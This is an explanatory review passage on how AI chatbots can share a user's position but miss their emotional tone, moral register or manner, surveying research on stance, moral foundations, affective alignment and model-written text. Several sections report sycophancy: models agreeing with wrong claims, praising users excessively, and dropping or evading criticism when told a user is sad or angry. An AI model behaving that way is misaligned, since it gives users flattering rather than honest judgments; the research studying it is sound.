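# When an AI shares your position but not your tone

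## Position, tone and moral register as separate things

When people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about contested questions, the answers have a tone as well as a position. Suppose a user who supports mask-wearing in an epidemic gets two answers that both favour masks. One is proud and loving, and describes every mask as a mark of honour and a sign of affection and respect for the neighbours. The other is full of grief for the people who died and the hopes they had put off, with a plea not to add to the suffering by going without a mask. A user whose mother died in the epidemic might find the proud answer unbearable, and a user who spent the year organising volunteers might find the grieving one useless.

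The pair comes from *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to show that emotion and position are distinct. The two statements differ in moral appeal as well as emotion, because honour and community are not quite the same values as lives saved. It is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others, including in experiments.

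### Four properties of a text

Position is the side a text takes on an issue, or the verdict it gives. Researchers who build software to detect it usually call it "stance", which *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, defines this way: "How an individual would answer a proposition." "Position" is the clearer term here because "stance" has too many meanings. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, counted 28 uses of the word in 19 studies. Ristilä, Tarkka and colleagues (2026), in *Hopes and Fears*, a study of emotion in Finnish parliamentary speeches, define stance as a combination of emotional expression, evaluation and position. That definition makes emotion part of stance, so nobody using it could ask how far the two differ.

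Emotional tone is the set of emotions a text expresses, such as anger, optimism or sadness. It is more specific than "sentiment", which a lot of text-analysis software labels as positive, negative or neutral. Anger and grief both count as negative sentiment, yet they can clash badly. For example, a man who is furious that his employer has dropped its mask rule might ask a chatbot to help him write a complaint, and the chatbot might agree with him but draft something mournful.

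Moral register is the values and the kind of moral reasoning a text appeals to. Suppose a retired sergeant wears a mask because the health authorities ordered it and he believes in following lawful orders. If a chatbot praises him for his compassion for the vulnerable, it shares his position on masks but appeals to a different value.

Manner is how a text addresses its reader, whether respectfully, coldly, familiarly or preachily. Two of the older definitions that Bhattacharya and colleagues review come close to this. One is about being warm and polite or distant and cold, and the other is about being friendly or dominating. A mismatch in manner occurs, for example, when a woman asks which mask to buy for a hospital visit because she already accepts her responsibility to others, but gets three paragraphs on that responsibility before a sound recommendation.

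A tone mismatch, then, is a gap between reader and text in emotional tone, moral register or manner, whatever the position.

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) offers a way to measure how separate position and tone are in what people write. It presents the first collection of tweets labeled for both. Crowdworkers judged whether the writers of more than 4,000 tweets were for or against one of five targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and legal abortion. A few months later, workers saw the tweets without the targets and judged only whether the language was positive or negative.

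The team then tested how well tone alone predicts position. They guessed positions from the human tone labels, using whichever mapping of tone to position worked best for each target. Averaged over the five targets, this method had an F-score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, with 100 as perfect) of 53.1. Always guessing the most common position scored 40.1, and a simple program based on the words themselves scored 58.0.

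Results varied widely around the average. For atheism, knowing the tone raised the score from 42.1 to 65.8. For abortion, it raised the score only from 40.3 to 41.3, probably because both sides write in protest. One Twitter user in the collection objects to treating pregnant women as incubators, and another asks who speaks for the baby. For climate change, the tone rule did worse than blind guessing. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) gives a starker example of opposing sides sharing a tone: a message grieving over civilian deaths may come from a supporter of the Palestinians or from someone mourning Israeli hostages.

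Tone is still some evidence of position. *Disentangled VAD Representations via a Variational Framework for Political Stance Detection* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the two in two tweet collections, one of them publicly released by Mohammad and colleagues. Supportive tweets tend to be positive and opposing ones negative, though supportive tweets in that older collection are mixed. Readers who encounter a tone unlike their own therefore have some reason to suspect that the AI disagrees with them, and part of their reaction may come from misjudging its position. An experiment can rule this out only if it makes the position unmistakable.

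### Agreement and tone as four cases

Position and tone together give four cases. The examples in the table are for one reader, who supports masks and is grieving for a parent.

| | Sounds right to the reader | Sounds wrong to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the reader | A sorrowful answer in favour of masks | A proud, upbeat answer in favour of masks (**the case at issue**) |
| Disagrees with the reader | A sorrowful answer against mask rules, about patients who died without seeing a familiar face | A breezy answer against mask rules that makes fun of worried people |

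Much of the relevant research is about the other three cells. Work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user says or feels regardless of merit, mostly concerns agreement that sounds right. Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the values of people who usually oppose it. Experiments on it, such as *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, concern disagreement that sounds right. Research on hostility between political camps is largely about disagreement that sounds wrong.

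Researchers have usually measured positional alignment, or how closely a model's positions match those of a group of people, with multiple-choice survey questions. The answers don't show tone, so He et al. proposed also measuring affective alignment, or how closely the emotions and moral values in a model's text match those in the group's own text.

Findings about one combination of position, tone and moral register do not automatically apply to another. If rudeness weakens an opponent's argument, that may be because the reader was already looking for a reason to reject it. A reader who already agrees has no such motive, and might forgive the rudeness or resent it more from an ally.

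### Moral foundations theory

The most common vocabulary for moral register comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed from 2004 onwards. The theory treats moral judgments as quick intuitions that people mostly justify afterwards. It sorts these intuitions into five foundations: care (concern for suffering), fairness (justice and equal treatment), loyalty (the claims of one's own group), authority (respect for rank and tradition) and purity or, for some writers, sanctity (sacredness and disgust). An argument for masks can appeal to any of them: masks spare the frail, everyone should carry the same burden, we protect our own, the health authorities have asked us to wear them, and a decent person keeps contagion away from the body.

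*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) compared the two groups in four studies, using ratings of abstract principles, judgments of scenarios, reactions to taboo trade-offs and word counts from sermons. Liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives used all five moral foundations more evenly.

For *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) surveyed 2,212 American volunteers. On a six-point scale of how relevant harm is to right and wrong, liberals averaged 4.00 and conservatives 3.43. For purity, the averages were 2.33 and 3.02. So conservatives gave purity more weight than liberals did, but still rated harm as more relevant than purity. When volunteers answered the same questions as they thought a "typical conservative" would, their average for harm was 2.46, almost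 a full point too low. Anyone who relies on this stereotype when writing for conservatives is likely to leave out concern about harm, which conservatives share.

The main doubt about such questionnaires is that they ask people to describe their own principles in the abstract, and people may describe a morality that suits their politics. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025) instead showed 1,598 Britons and 2,375 Americans short descriptions of specific wrongs, two at a time, and asked which was worse. Left and right ranked the wrongs in much the same order, even at the political extremes. When another 2,321 Americans compared the abstract questionnaire items in the same way, the familiar gap between left and right reappeared.

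Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, had already found that the gap is real but varies with country, race and interest in politics. They pooled 89 samples with 33,804 people and compared them with the much larger dataset from YourMorals.org, a website where volunteers take the questionnaire. The effects from the website looked inflated. In a plain-language account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas adds that among Black and Hispanic people with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ at all.

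The doubt about questionnaires is less damaging for tone mismatch than it looks, because moral register is how people talk and justify themselves, which is roughly what a questionnaire on stated principles measures. Two people whose gut reactions agree could still be put off by each other's reasons. The evidence from language itself is thin, though. A large replication of the sermon analysis had a success rate of about 30%, with effects roughly 38 times smaller than the original ones.

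Researchers also dispute whether people's politics shape their morals or the reverse. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019, summarised by Penn State) measured the same people's politics and morals at several points in time. They found that political ideology predicted moral foundations, but moral foundations did not predict ideology. When someone reads a chatbot's answer, their own values matter far more than which came first. A party label is only a rough guide to those values, especially for people who care little about politics.

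### Utilitarian and deontological reasoning

Moral register includes the kind of reasoning as well as the values. Utilitarian reasoning judges an act by its total consequences for everyone it affects. Asked whether a hospital may turn away a visitor who refuses a mask, a utilitarian adviser would weigh the infections prevented against the misery of a patient left alone. Deontological reasoning judges an act by moral rules and duties, which forbid or require some things regardless of the results. A deontological adviser would ask what the hospital owes its patients, and would hold to the answer even when acting otherwise might do more good.

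Both advisers could side with the hospital, sharing a position but differing in register. But in the dilemmas psychologists favour, such as whether to kill one person to save five, the two kinds of reasoning usually lead to opposite verdicts. An experiment that uses these dilemmas to compare them changes position and register at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of register.

Blankenship, Craig and Machacek point out in *The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning* that measures of deontological reasoning tend to use rigid phrases like "always" and "never". A reader might accept a rule but dislike how rigidly it is worded. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports three studies of American and British online workers, using a method that separates sensitivity to consequences from sensitivity to moral norms. Liberals were more sensitive to consequences than conservatives were, but the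 two groups did not differ in sensitivity to norms, so it would be a mistake to treat talk of rules as a sign of conservatism.

### Trust, deference, legitimacy and oversight

A wrong tone could change four things that people often confuse, including trust and deference. Trust is a person's belief, stated or shown, that an adviser is competent and means well. Deference is changing one's judgment or action to follow the advice.

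A person can defer to a chatbot while barely trusting it. Late at night, a father asks a chatbot whether his feverish daughter needs a doctor. He already suspects that she does, and the chatbot agrees, but its chirpy tone convinces him that it neither understands the problem nor cares about it. He drives her to the hospital anyway, because a wasted trip would take an hour and staying at home might be far worse. He would rate his trust in the chatbot near the bottom of a scale, even though he deferred to it completely.

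Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an adviser is entitled to be heard or obeyed on a question. A widow may trust a chatbot on inheritance law and still feel that no machine is entitled to tell her to forgive her brother, even if she was already inclined to.

Oversight means that people check a model's outputs and correct the model or refuse to rely on it. Unlike the other three, it can get worse as trust increases. For example, a clerk in a benefits office who reviews letters drafted by a model may stop reading them closely if they are warm and sensible. If the tone irritates her, she may read with more suspicion, or she may skim to finish sooner. Asking her how much she trusts the model would not show which of these happens, so someone would have to plant errors in the drafts and count how many she catches.

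## Comparing the tone of model text with human text

To find out whether models have a tone of their own, researchers collect what people have written about an issue, ask a model to write about the same issue, and run both through software that scores emotions or values. Comparing the scores shows whether the tone differs and in which direction, but not whether a reader would mind the difference.

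He et al. worked out the method in the most detail. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are out of date. The method still matters because it shows what a score for affective alignment means and where that score can mislead.

### From tweets to a score

The human text came from two large collections of tweets from the United States. One has about nine million tweets on COVID-19 from 2020 and 2021, and the other has about 12 million on abortion from the year the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The team classified users as liberal or conservative by the news sites they linked to, and sorted the tweets into narrow topics such as "mask mandates and policies".

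Thirty-six models wrote tweets on the same topics. Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text. Others were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly. In the default condition, each model wrote 2,000 tweets per topic in response to ten versions of a request such as "Share your thoughts on [topic] in a tweet." In the "steered" condition, the prompt also asked for a liberal or a conservative viewpoint.

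One classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) then scored every tweet, human or not, for 11 emotions. Another scored the five moral foundations, with separate scores for upholding and violating each one, such as care and harm. Averaging the scores over a topic gives a profile, for example 60% anger and 40% optimism. Affective alignment is one minus the distance between the model's profile and the group's, averaged over all *n* topics:

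*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ [1 − JSD(model's profile on topic *i*, group's profile on topic *i*)]

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which with base-2 logarithms ranges from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles that share no emotions. For example, if there were only two emotions, the human tweets might be 0.6 anger and 0.4 optimism, and the model's 0.2 anger and 0.8 optimism.

1. Average the two profiles, which gives 0.4 anger and 0.6 optimism.
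2. Measure how far each profile is from that average. For the human tweets this is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.6), or about 0.117. For the model it is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6), or about 0.132.
3. Take the mean of the two results, about 0.125, and then its square root, about 0.35.

The distance is about 0.35, so the alignment is about 0.65.

For emotions, the team first adjusted each profile for how similar the emotions are, using the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions. Joy and love, which are neighbours on the wheel, get a similarity of 0.875, anger and optimism get 0.625, and joy and sadness, which are opposites, get 0. After this adjustment, and with the profiles rescaled to add up to one, the distance in the example drops from 0.35 to about 0.08, and the alignment rises to about 0.92.

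So an emotion score of 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds. The wheel also places anger closer to optimism than to sadness (0.5) or pessimism (0.375), which is counterintuitive. The models wrote optimistically where people wrote angrily, so the emotion scores probably understate the gap. The moral scores had no such adjustment and showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the main finding doesn't depend on the adjustment.

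### What the 36 models did

To interpret the scores, He and colleagues compared them with the alignment between liberals and conservatives. On two of the most divisive subjects in American politics, nearly all the models produced tweets that were further in tone from either camp's than the two camps' tweets were from each other. GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT, scored lower than the base models.

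On COVID-19, every model was closer to liberals than to conservatives. On abortion there was no consistent lean.

The team looked more closely at the tweets GPT-3.5 and a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 generated about mask mandates. By default, both models' tweets expressed far more optimism than human tweets, and far less anger and disgust. They also referred more to care and loyalty, and less to harm and defiance of authority. Their emotions were concentrated in fewer categories than those in the human tweets.

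He and colleagues suspect that developers, worried about risks, trained the models to be relentlessly optimistic. That can't be the whole explanation, because base models also fell short without such training.

On COVID-19, steering moved eight of the 12 instruction-tuned models closer to the group named in the prompt. The effect was smaller on abortion, and base models hardly changed. Almost every model was still less aligned with the named group than the two camps were with each other. Asking for a conservative tweet often brought a model closer to liberals as well, probably because the request replaced some of the cheerfulness with negative emotions, which are common in both camps' tweets. On COVID-19, the models leaned towards liberals about as much after steering as before.

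### Is it really a gap in tone?

The default prompts asked for thoughts on a topic without saying which side to take, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in position. Suppose half of the people tweeting about masks support mandates and half oppose them, and that anger makes up 40% of the supporters' emotion and 80% of the opponents'. The overall human profile is then 60% anger. Now suppose a model writes only in support of mandates, with 40% anger. Its tone exactly matches that of the people it agrees with, but its alignment, without the similarity adjustment, is only about 0.83. Steering doesn't fully solve this, because "conservative" is not a position on masks. Position and tone also don't necessarily shift together. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that positions on Reddit grew further apart while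 hostility fell.

The classifiers are a weak point too. On human tweets, both had F-scores of about 71 out of 100. He et al. argue that this matters little because they used the same classifiers on human and AI text and cared only about differences. That holds only if the classifiers make the same errors on both. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), a study of six models in English and Arabic, found that classifiers trained on human writing were poor at recognising several emotions in AI text, while classifiers trained on AI text did much better on it. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from classifiers misidentifying emotions in AI text.

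He and colleagues suggest that future studies could use language models as the classifiers. That isn't an easy fix, at least for moral content. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models missed a lot of the moral language in social media posts, even with carefully designed prompts.

A third problem is the choice of tweets as the standard. People often tweet to vent or to win an argument in front of strangers, whereas an assistant usually answers one person who wants help. The two camps were also writing on the same platform about the same day's news, while the models were given only a topic, so some of the gap may be a difference between kinds of writing. He and colleagues don't claim that more alignment is always better, and they say it could do harm in diplomacy, courts and news reporting.

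Because a profile describes a group, a model could score a perfect 1 while giving angry answers to grieving people and mournful answers to angry people, as long as the totals for each emotion matched. Affective alignment is therefore only loosely related to tone mismatch, which concerns one reader and one text.

To isolate tone, researchers would start with human texts whose position readers have already labelled. They would tell the model which side to argue and compare its text only with human texts on that side. The human texts should have a similar purpose to the model's, such as advising a friend. Readers who don't know which texts came from a model would rate the emotions in each text, and other readers would check that the position hadn't changed. This check matters because emotional wording in a prompt can shift a model's moral verdict, as *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in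 Large Language Models?* (2026) found.

The texts should also match in their facts and forecasts. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested how 16 models estimate probabilities and found that 14 were too optimistic and two, both from Anthropic, were too pessimistic. Optimism in estimates is different from a cheerful tone. If a model says that a mask rule will probably end the outbreak by spring, a worried reader may object to the forecast rather than the tone.

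### Continuing and revising what people wrote

Some newer studies get closer to this design by starting from a text that a person has written. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gave 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change to Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one task the models replied to the text. In the other, they were instructed to imagine that they were the author and continue writing. The second task comes closer to holding position fixed, since a continuation should stay on the same side as the original text.

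Much of the emotion in the human text disappeared in the models' text. When Gemma continued angry Reddit comments, the software classed only 34% of the continuations as angry. Continuations of fearful comments stayed fearful 38% of the time, and continuations of sad comments stayed sad only 13% of the time. Many of the rest became neutral. The effect was stronger in Gemma's replies, where more than half of the comments in every emotional category got a neutral answer. The other models' text also mostly showed weaker emotions than the originals, and Claude and Llama 3.3 were especially neutral. There were exceptions, such as Gemma answering 21% of disgusted comments with anger.

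The team also had another model rate 480 of the outputs for faithfulness to the original post, and most scored high. A human reviewer agreed with 75% of the ratings. Someone furious about a flooded street might therefore get a continuation that makes the same case in the tone of a policy briefing. However, faithfulness is not quite the same as position, and a continuation could stay on topic while softening the author's view.

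Xu and colleagues found neutrality, while He and colleagues found optimism. This may be partly because the emotion classifier that He and colleagues used had no neutral category, so it couldn't show a loss of emotion as such.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on revision. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's.

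They measured tone by counting words that a dictionary links to particular emotions. The students' own revisions usually changed these counts by less than 5%. In the models' general revisions, positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, which removed much of the first-person voice.

This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found that models toned emotion down. Both results could hold if models pull text towards a moderate tone, more emotional than a student essay but less emotional than an angry tweet. But the two teams measured emotion differently, so the comparison is rough.

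The revisions also changed what the writers argued. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". This turned a doubt about the technology into a condition for adopting it. The student might notice a difference and attribute it to tone, when the argument had also changed.

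In an experiment from the same paper, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with help from GPT-4o mini. Those who relied on it heavily judged their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without it judged theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the result. So people can be satisfied with a text that sounds less like them, although those who chose to rely on the model may have cared less about their voice to begin with.

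### Emails with a fixed message

Workplace emails make a useful test because the decision is often settled before anyone starts writing, so a warm email and a cold one can give the same answer. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a game as a human resources officer at an invented company. In one of its five scenarios, the officer must tell a valued new engineer that he can't have a private office, without dampening his enthusiasm for the job.

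The team collected more than 600 emails and had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate them for empathy and formality from 1 to 7, after checking that its ratings agreed well with people's. Nearly all the emails by models were formal and empathetic. People's emails varied much more, and some were casual, curt or dismissive. Some of the curtness came from players getting annoyed with the game after failing several times.

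When models rewrote the human emails, the emails moved towards the same formal and empathetic style. Those that started furthest from it changed the most. The researchers think many of the originals had the right message in the wrong tone.

Getting a model to write in the opposite style was harder. The team asked one version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 for emails with as little empathy and formality as possible, and it failed until they gave it examples written by people. Even with the examples, blunt human emails were much less predictable to the model than its own. Someone who has already sent a company four polite complaints may want the fifth to sound angry. The model would argue the customer's case but might still produce another polite complaint.

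The models' style helped them in the game. People succeeded in 23.5% of their attempts, while the best two models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, succeeded in 48% and 54%. In the private office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed about 40% of the time when they wrote alone, and almost always when they rewrote human drafts. But GPT-4o played the employees and decided who passed, so the scores reflect one model's judgments of the emails. A real engineer might find the same warmth fake.

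Every email gave the same refusal, but the tone, reasons and offers varied. Some emails offered noise-cancelling headphones as a consolation, and others pointed out that the engineer's new salary was higher than his old one. Among models acting as judges, weaker ones tended to like the salary remark and stronger ones tended to dislike it. The researchers considered it tactless.

### Imitating particular people

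A harder test is to ask a model to sound like a particular person. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, could reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of real users. Most of the models were small, with one large version of Llama for comparison. The team trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. At first it was right at least 85% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The large Llama was no harder to detect than the small models, and instruction-tuned models were easier to detect than base models.

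The researchers then tried to make the replies more convincing. Adding a description of the user's personality had no effect or made them slightly less convincing. Adding ten of the user's real replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by about two to six percentage points, and adding relevant older posts lowered it by another two to ten. Further training on users' posts had mixed effects. When the team also generated 20 replies each time and kept the most human-looking one, accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%.

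Emotional tone was the hardest difference to remove. After the improvements, hashtags and emojis were less of a giveaway, but toxicity and words for positive or negative emotion still helped to distinguish model text from human text. The strongest single clue, though, was average word length.

Pagan and colleagues also report a trade-off between sounding human and keeping the meaning. They scored how similar each model reply was in meaning to what the user had written, with 1 meaning the same. On Reddit, typical similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 as replies became harder to detect as AI-written. On Bluesky, choosing the reply closest in meaning out of 20 raised similarity from 0.36 to 0.51, but didn't reliably make replies harder to detect.

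If this trade-off is real, a model that learns a user's tone may drift from the user's position. The evidence for it is mixed. The most human-sounding of the 20 replies was also the closest in meaning 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance, so the two qualities look more unrelated than opposed. The similarity score also doesn't measure position, since "masks work" and "masks don't work" share a topic and most of their words.

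Other studies also find that describing a person or group to a model is a weak way to make it match their tone. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) found that training a model on an online community's posts matched the community's emotions and toxicity better than prompting did. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tested the newer models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on simulating reactions to 2,194 posts in 207 Reddit communities, and found that telling them which community they were imitating did not reliably make the reactions more realistic. Famous individuals are not much easier to imitate, even though their writing is common in the training data. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitate tweets by Donald Trump and Barack Obama and poems by Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth. Software could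 still easily distinguish the imitations from the originals, and the models did not fully reproduce the emotional density of the human writing.

Readers notice the differences between model text and human text less than software does. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one written by a model, and asked which was human. They chose correctly 61% of the time overall, 66% when GPT-4o had written the fake and 56% when Llama 3 had.

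The researchers then looked at how the 58 most successful participants had told the two apart. About half mentioned tone, which the researchers defined as a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour, and about a fifth mentioned stiff or overly polished language. So the best readers rely most on tone, but many people miss it in a short discussion among strangers. They might notice it more in an answer about their own mother's death.

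### Moral foundations in models

Most of the evidence on moral register comes from giving models questionnaires. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". In one, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis compared the models' answers with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

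The models ordered the foundations roughly as people did, but on average they were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty (a sixth foundation in some versions of the theory). They were more lenient about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The difference was largest for loyalty, which Kirgis suggests often conflicts with honesty, a trait developers train for directly.

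Kirgis describes the pattern as a liberal slant. But Blumenau and Lauderdale found that the left and right rank specific wrongs similarly, so a model that differs from the average American on such questions may differ from both.

For most developers, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. The newest models in the set, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, date from the first half of 2025, and it's unclear whether the trend has continued. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites a 2024 study in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely.

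These ratings are judgments, so they measure position more than tone. A model could rate the girl's disobedience as her father would but cite the danger of driving at night, while he objects to the disobedience itself. Kirgis therefore also analysed the reasons models gave for their ratings. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, used less language about care and fairness than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which roughly matched the differences in their ratings. The analysis compared models with one another rather than with people, so it doesn't show how much their reasons differ from those of any group of readers.

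A model's moral register can also vary. *Tracing Moral Foundations* describes earlier research on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their moral justifications to what they could infer about the user's identity. A model with information about its reader may therefore sound closer to that reader's values than we would expect from its questionnaire answers.

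## Experiments that change wording or tone and watch the position

Comparisons of model text with human text show that the tone often differs, but they don't show whether someone could change a model's tone without changing its position. To test this, researchers reword the question, tell the model how the user feels, train it to write in a different tone, or alter its internal activity while it writes. Then they check whether it still takes the same side.

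### Politically loaded wording

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change sides when the same question is worded differently, for example with "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". It covered ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, including abortion, gun control and the war in Gaza. It tested seven open-weight models, including Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3.6, and three closed ones: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

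In the first test, each question came in two versions that differed only in their loaded terms. One question was whether Britain should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and its other version used "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation" instead. The models answered on a five-point scale and, separately, in up to 50 words of free text. Three of the ten models then scored the free-text answers on the same scale.

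Every model's answers shifted towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. The average gap between the two versions was 0.74 points. The position reversed, meaning the two answers fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint, in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models (24.0% in multiple choice and 9.8% in free text) and in 4.2% for the closed ones. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9% of its multiple-choice pairs, while the other two reversed in less than 1%. The open-weight models' free-text rate is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the answers.

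A second test changed the premise, and the average gap grew to 1.14 points. One free-text question was how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another was how immigration depresses wages. This larger gap is weaker evidence of a change in position, because a model can explain how immigration might lower wages without changing its view of immigration policy. The multiple-choice statements have a similar problem, since a model can agree without contradiction that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits and that they lower some wages.

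In a third test, the question stayed the same but followed a short description of the user. The user's stated politics affected the answers far more than race, gender, age or education did. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.48 for Qwen 3.6.

The test of loaded terms bears most directly on tone, because people's vocabulary is part of their moral register. But "unprovoked" is also a claim about who started the war, so a model that accepts it is answering a slightly different question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured only the position of the answers, though earlier research on moral mimicry suggests that the models' justifications would have changed too.

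### Telling the model how the user feels

In models, "sycophancy" describes a pattern in the output, not a motive. One form is agreement, which concerns the model's position. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and a model that agrees, though it normally answers correctly. Another form is praise, such as telling users how brilliant they are, which is part of the model's manner. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can do either without the other, and finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of something the user contributed.

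Sycophancy is harder to measure on questions without a right answer. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* by comparing each model with itself. They took 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion. First they asked seven models to comment on each post as if a third party had written it, using five wordings of the request and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post as a message from the user, with no instructions. GPT-4.1 labelled the verdicts, and on a sample its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators.

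In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who was a jerk at college, says nothing about it and pushes the other jurors during deliberations. When a model commented on "the narrator", it called this conduct highly unethical and a severe breach of duty. When it addressed the juror, it suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When the prompt included a note that the user had been feeling sad lately, the model told the juror that a sense of satisfaction was understandable.

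All seven models softened their verdicts this way. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, its reply to the user dropped that judgment 27.7% of the time. For Llama 3.3 the figure was 46.3%. Shifts in the other direction were rare, with Llama making them in 4.0% of cases and Claude in none.

Part of this gap may exist because only the first prompt asked for an evaluation. A model given only a story, without a request to judge, might respond with sympathy, and the labels counted a reply that found no fault as clearing the user. The effect of emotion is easier to interpret because the two conditions differed only in the information the model had about the user's feelings.

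The team added the emotion through a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The line described the user as sad, angry, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. On the posts about conflicts, loneliness made models drop their criticism 12.9 percentage points more often on average. Distress added 10.3 points, and even joy added 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, by 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion, while Claude and Llama changed least. But Claude responded more when users described their own feelings in an earlier message, a condition in which distress added 16 points.

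Negative emotions moved the models from disagreeing with an unpopular opinion to taking no side, but rarely to agreeing with it. When the user was angry, GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no position rose by 63.2 points. Li and colleagues call this "evasive sycophancy". The models validated the user's feelings, rephrased the opinion, asked a question or talked about how heated online discussions can get.

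The team also measured tone separately from the verdict. Every model was more empathetic when it knew the user's emotion, whatever the emotion was, and usually hedged more. Some replies became gentler but kept the same verdict, so tone can change without the position changing. But in 46 of 49 combinations of model and emotion, knowing the user's emotion also made the emotions in the reply match those in the post less closely. The mismatch was greatest in replies that took no side. Someone who posts a furious account and mentions being lonely may therefore get less criticism, but in a soothing tone that doesn't suit the post. This is close to agreement in the wrong tone, though a reply that avoids disagreeing doesn't necessarily agree.

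*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that joyful and encouraging prompts drew more positive responses than angry or insecure ones. This may not contradict the finding that lonely users get less criticism, because the study measured how positive the responses were, which mixes tone with verdict.

### Training a model to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher changed the tone of the model itself in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make the 3,667 responses warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five models on the result: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o.

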